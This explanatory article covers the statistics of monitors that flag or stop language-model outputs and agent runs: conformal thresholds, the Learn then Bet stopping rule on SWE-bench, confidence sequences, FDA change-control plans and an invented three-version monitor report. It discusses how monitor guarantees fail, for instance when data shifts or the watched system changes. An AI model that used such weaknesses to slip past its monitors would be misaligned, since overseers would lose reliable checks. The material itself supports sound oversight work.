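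The guarantee doesn't cover the catch rate, or the burden on any particular day or group of users. A monitor that assigned scores at random could also hold its burden at 5%. If a real monitor's separation got worse, the method would keep the burden steady while the catch rate fell, and recipients would notice nothing unusual, so the operator still needs to audit unflagged outputs regularly.

The warning burden is much easier to track. In the earlier audit example, the monitor flagged 200 of about 9,605 correct outputs, a burden of 2.08%. Treating all 9,500 unflagged outputs as correct gives 2.06%, so when missed errors are rare, checking only the flagged outputs is enough to estimate the burden.

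### CRC Monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple monitor that can stop a language model while it is still writing. A second model, the verifier, scores the unfinished answer after every step. High scores mean the answer looks sound, and the monitor flags the answer the first time the score falls below a threshold. Others call it CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control, the method that sets the threshold.

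The method takes *n* correct answers, counts how many each possible threshold would wrongly flag, and picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies:

(wrongly flagged answers + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ burden limit

With 99 correct answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may wrongly flag at most four of them. With 19, it may flag none, and with fewer than 19, no threshold qualifies. That minimum of 19 is far lower than Gao's 59 because this guarantee is weaker. It limits the average burden over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so a single sample can still give a higher burden. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that stays within the limit for nearly all samples, but its catch rate was lower.

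The researchers compared the monitor with *E-valuator* (2025), a more complex method that analyses the whole history of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, gives approximate results for a burden limit of 20%.

| Test | Catch rate, CRC Monitor | Catch rate, e-valuator | Share of the text written at the flag, CRC Monitor | Same, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
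| Mathematics by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

CRC Monitor flags earlier in three of the four tests, but in the other it misses many more harmful conversations. The verifier sometimes matters more than the rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's own word probabilities, the catch rate at a limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

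Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral solved 26%. With a burden of 20% for both models, about 29% of the flags would be right for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 92% for Mistral.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration answers and future answers are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix and that their order carries no information. This assumption can fail if the watched model is updated or users start asking different questions. An update to the verifier changes the scores, so the operator has to calibrate again. E-valuator's false-alarm guarantee can also fail when it has to estimate how typical a score history is, and one version exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's answers.

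### Learn then Bet

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that learns from complete past runs when to stop an AI agent that is likely to fail. In use, however, the monitor can use only what the agent has done so far.

The learning stage searches for combinations of simple conditions, such as repeated actions and tool errors, that are often true in failed runs and less often true in successful ones. The researchers started with 5,356 candidate conditions, and the final monitor had seven rules. At each step, the monitor signals if any rule applies.

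The betting stage decides when there have been enough signals to stop the run. It starts with a stake of 1. With the published settings, each step with a signal multiplies the stake by about 1.07, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.77. The monitor stops the agent if the stake reaches 100, but never before step 50. The stake grows over time only if more than about 81% of steps have a signal, and even with a signal in every step, it takes 73 steps to reach 100. The limit of 100 comes from Ville's inequality, under which a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100.

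Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming tasks, with a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation.

| | Learning runs | Evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs stopped (catch rate) | 46 of 146 (32%) | 29 of 98 (30%) |
| Successful runs stopped (burden) | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |
| Tokens saved | 38.80% | 34.46% |

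Stopping runs early reduced the number of solved tasks from 22 to 19 but cut token use by about a third, so the agent solved about 32% more tasks per token. This is worthwhile for someone who can use the saved tokens on other tasks, but not for someone who needs those three solutions.

With only 22 successful runs, the 95% interval for the burden is about 3% to 35%. The settings allowed for a burden of about 11%, plus a margin for sampling and unstable learning. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but only a weak test of it. Precision was 91%, mostly because 82% of the runs failed.

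The guarantee holds only if past and future successful runs are exchangeable, and past and future failed runs are too. The share of failures can change, but not the character of the runs within each group. The learning must also be stable, meaning that leaving one run out of the training data wouldn't change the monitor's behaviour much. Chen and colleagues freeze the monitor after training. If the agent later learned to avoid repeated actions, its failures would look different and the guarantee would no longer hold.

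### Why repeated checks find false improvements

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at each check. If an operator compares a monitor with its predecessor on new data every month for a year, and nothing has really changed, there is a 46% chance that at least one comparison shows a significant difference and a 26% chance that at least one falsely shows an improvement. Repeatedly checking one growing set of data is less risky at first, with about a 19% chance of a false difference after ten looks. But the chance keeps rising with more looks, so an operator who keeps checking until a good result appears will eventually get one, even if the monitor is no better.

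Automatic alarms have the same weakness because they may run thousands of checks. In Prati and de Faria's simulations, thresholds suitable for a single check raised at least one false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs in which nothing had changed.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at the same time with, say, 95% probability, so the operator can check the interval after every output and stop whenever the answer is clear. Leong describes a way to build one using the same betting idea as Chen and colleagues. For each possible catch rate, the method bets a stake against that value as results come in. If the value is correct, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. At any moment, the interval contains the values whose stakes have not grown that much.

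The intervals are wider in return. At the sample size it works best for, a common type is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval, so plus or minus 5 points would become about 8. At other sample sizes, the difference is larger. Leong found that a moving window breaks the guarantee because it discards old results. A confidence sequence also can't correct biased labels. An operator who tests five candidate versions at once needs a stricter limit for each, such as 1% instead of 5%.

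### Planned changes to medical AI

A manufacturer of medical software in the United States normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing its product. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

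A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The manufacturer can then release a new version without another submission if the version follows the plan, but a change outside the plan may need a new review.

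Small declines can add up under rules like these. Suppose the rule lets each new version's catch rate be up to 2 points below its predecessor's, to allow for chance. Five versions in a row could pass while the catch rate fell from 80% to 70%. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon call this problem "bio-creep" in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021). The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces. In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules, but rules that limited the number of bad approvals over time kept it under control and still let most useful changes through.

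The FDA's requirement to assess all the changes together addresses part of this risk. A manufacturer can reduce it further by testing every version against both the previous version and the original, on data that developers haven't used to choose between versions.

### A report on three versions

This invented example covers three versions of one monitor, each of which checked 20,000 outputs in a month. Reviewers checked every flagged output and a random sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs. The developers also ran each version on a fixed test set with 400 errors, using a threshold chosen on other data to give a burden of 5%. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

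| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in use | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Estimated error rate | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Catch rate in use | 60% (55–65%) | 75% (70–80%) | 72% (64–79%) |
| Burden in use | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Catch rate at 5% burden, fixed test set | 60% (55–65%) | 61% (56–66%) | 72% (67–76%) |
| Flags per 100 outputs | 10.5 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| Unflagged outputs audited | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
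| Errors found in the audit | 89 | 61 | 31 |

Version 2 has the highest catch rate in use, but its catch rate at a fixed warning burden is almost the same as Version 1's, so nearly all of the gain came from a lower threshold. Version 3 is a better monitor, but its threshold of 0.74 isn't evidence of this, because retraining changed what the scores mean.

Since every version checked the same 400 errors, the developers can compare any two more precisely by counting the errors that only one of them caught. If Version 3 caught 68 that Version 1 missed, and Version 1 caught 20 that Version 3 missed, the improvement is 12 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 16.

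Recipients may not feel that Version 3 is better. About 43% of its flags are right, compared with 57% for Version 1, because the watched system now makes half as many errors. The interval for its catch rate in use is also the widest of the three, because an audit of the same size found only 31 errors. To keep the interval as narrow as before, the operator would need to audit more outputs as the system improves.

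These are ordinary confidence intervals, so they suit one planned comparison. An operator who checks the figures every week should publish confidence sequences instead. A monitor that learns continuously has no distinct versions, but its operator can save a copy on the first of each month and report on the copies in the same way.
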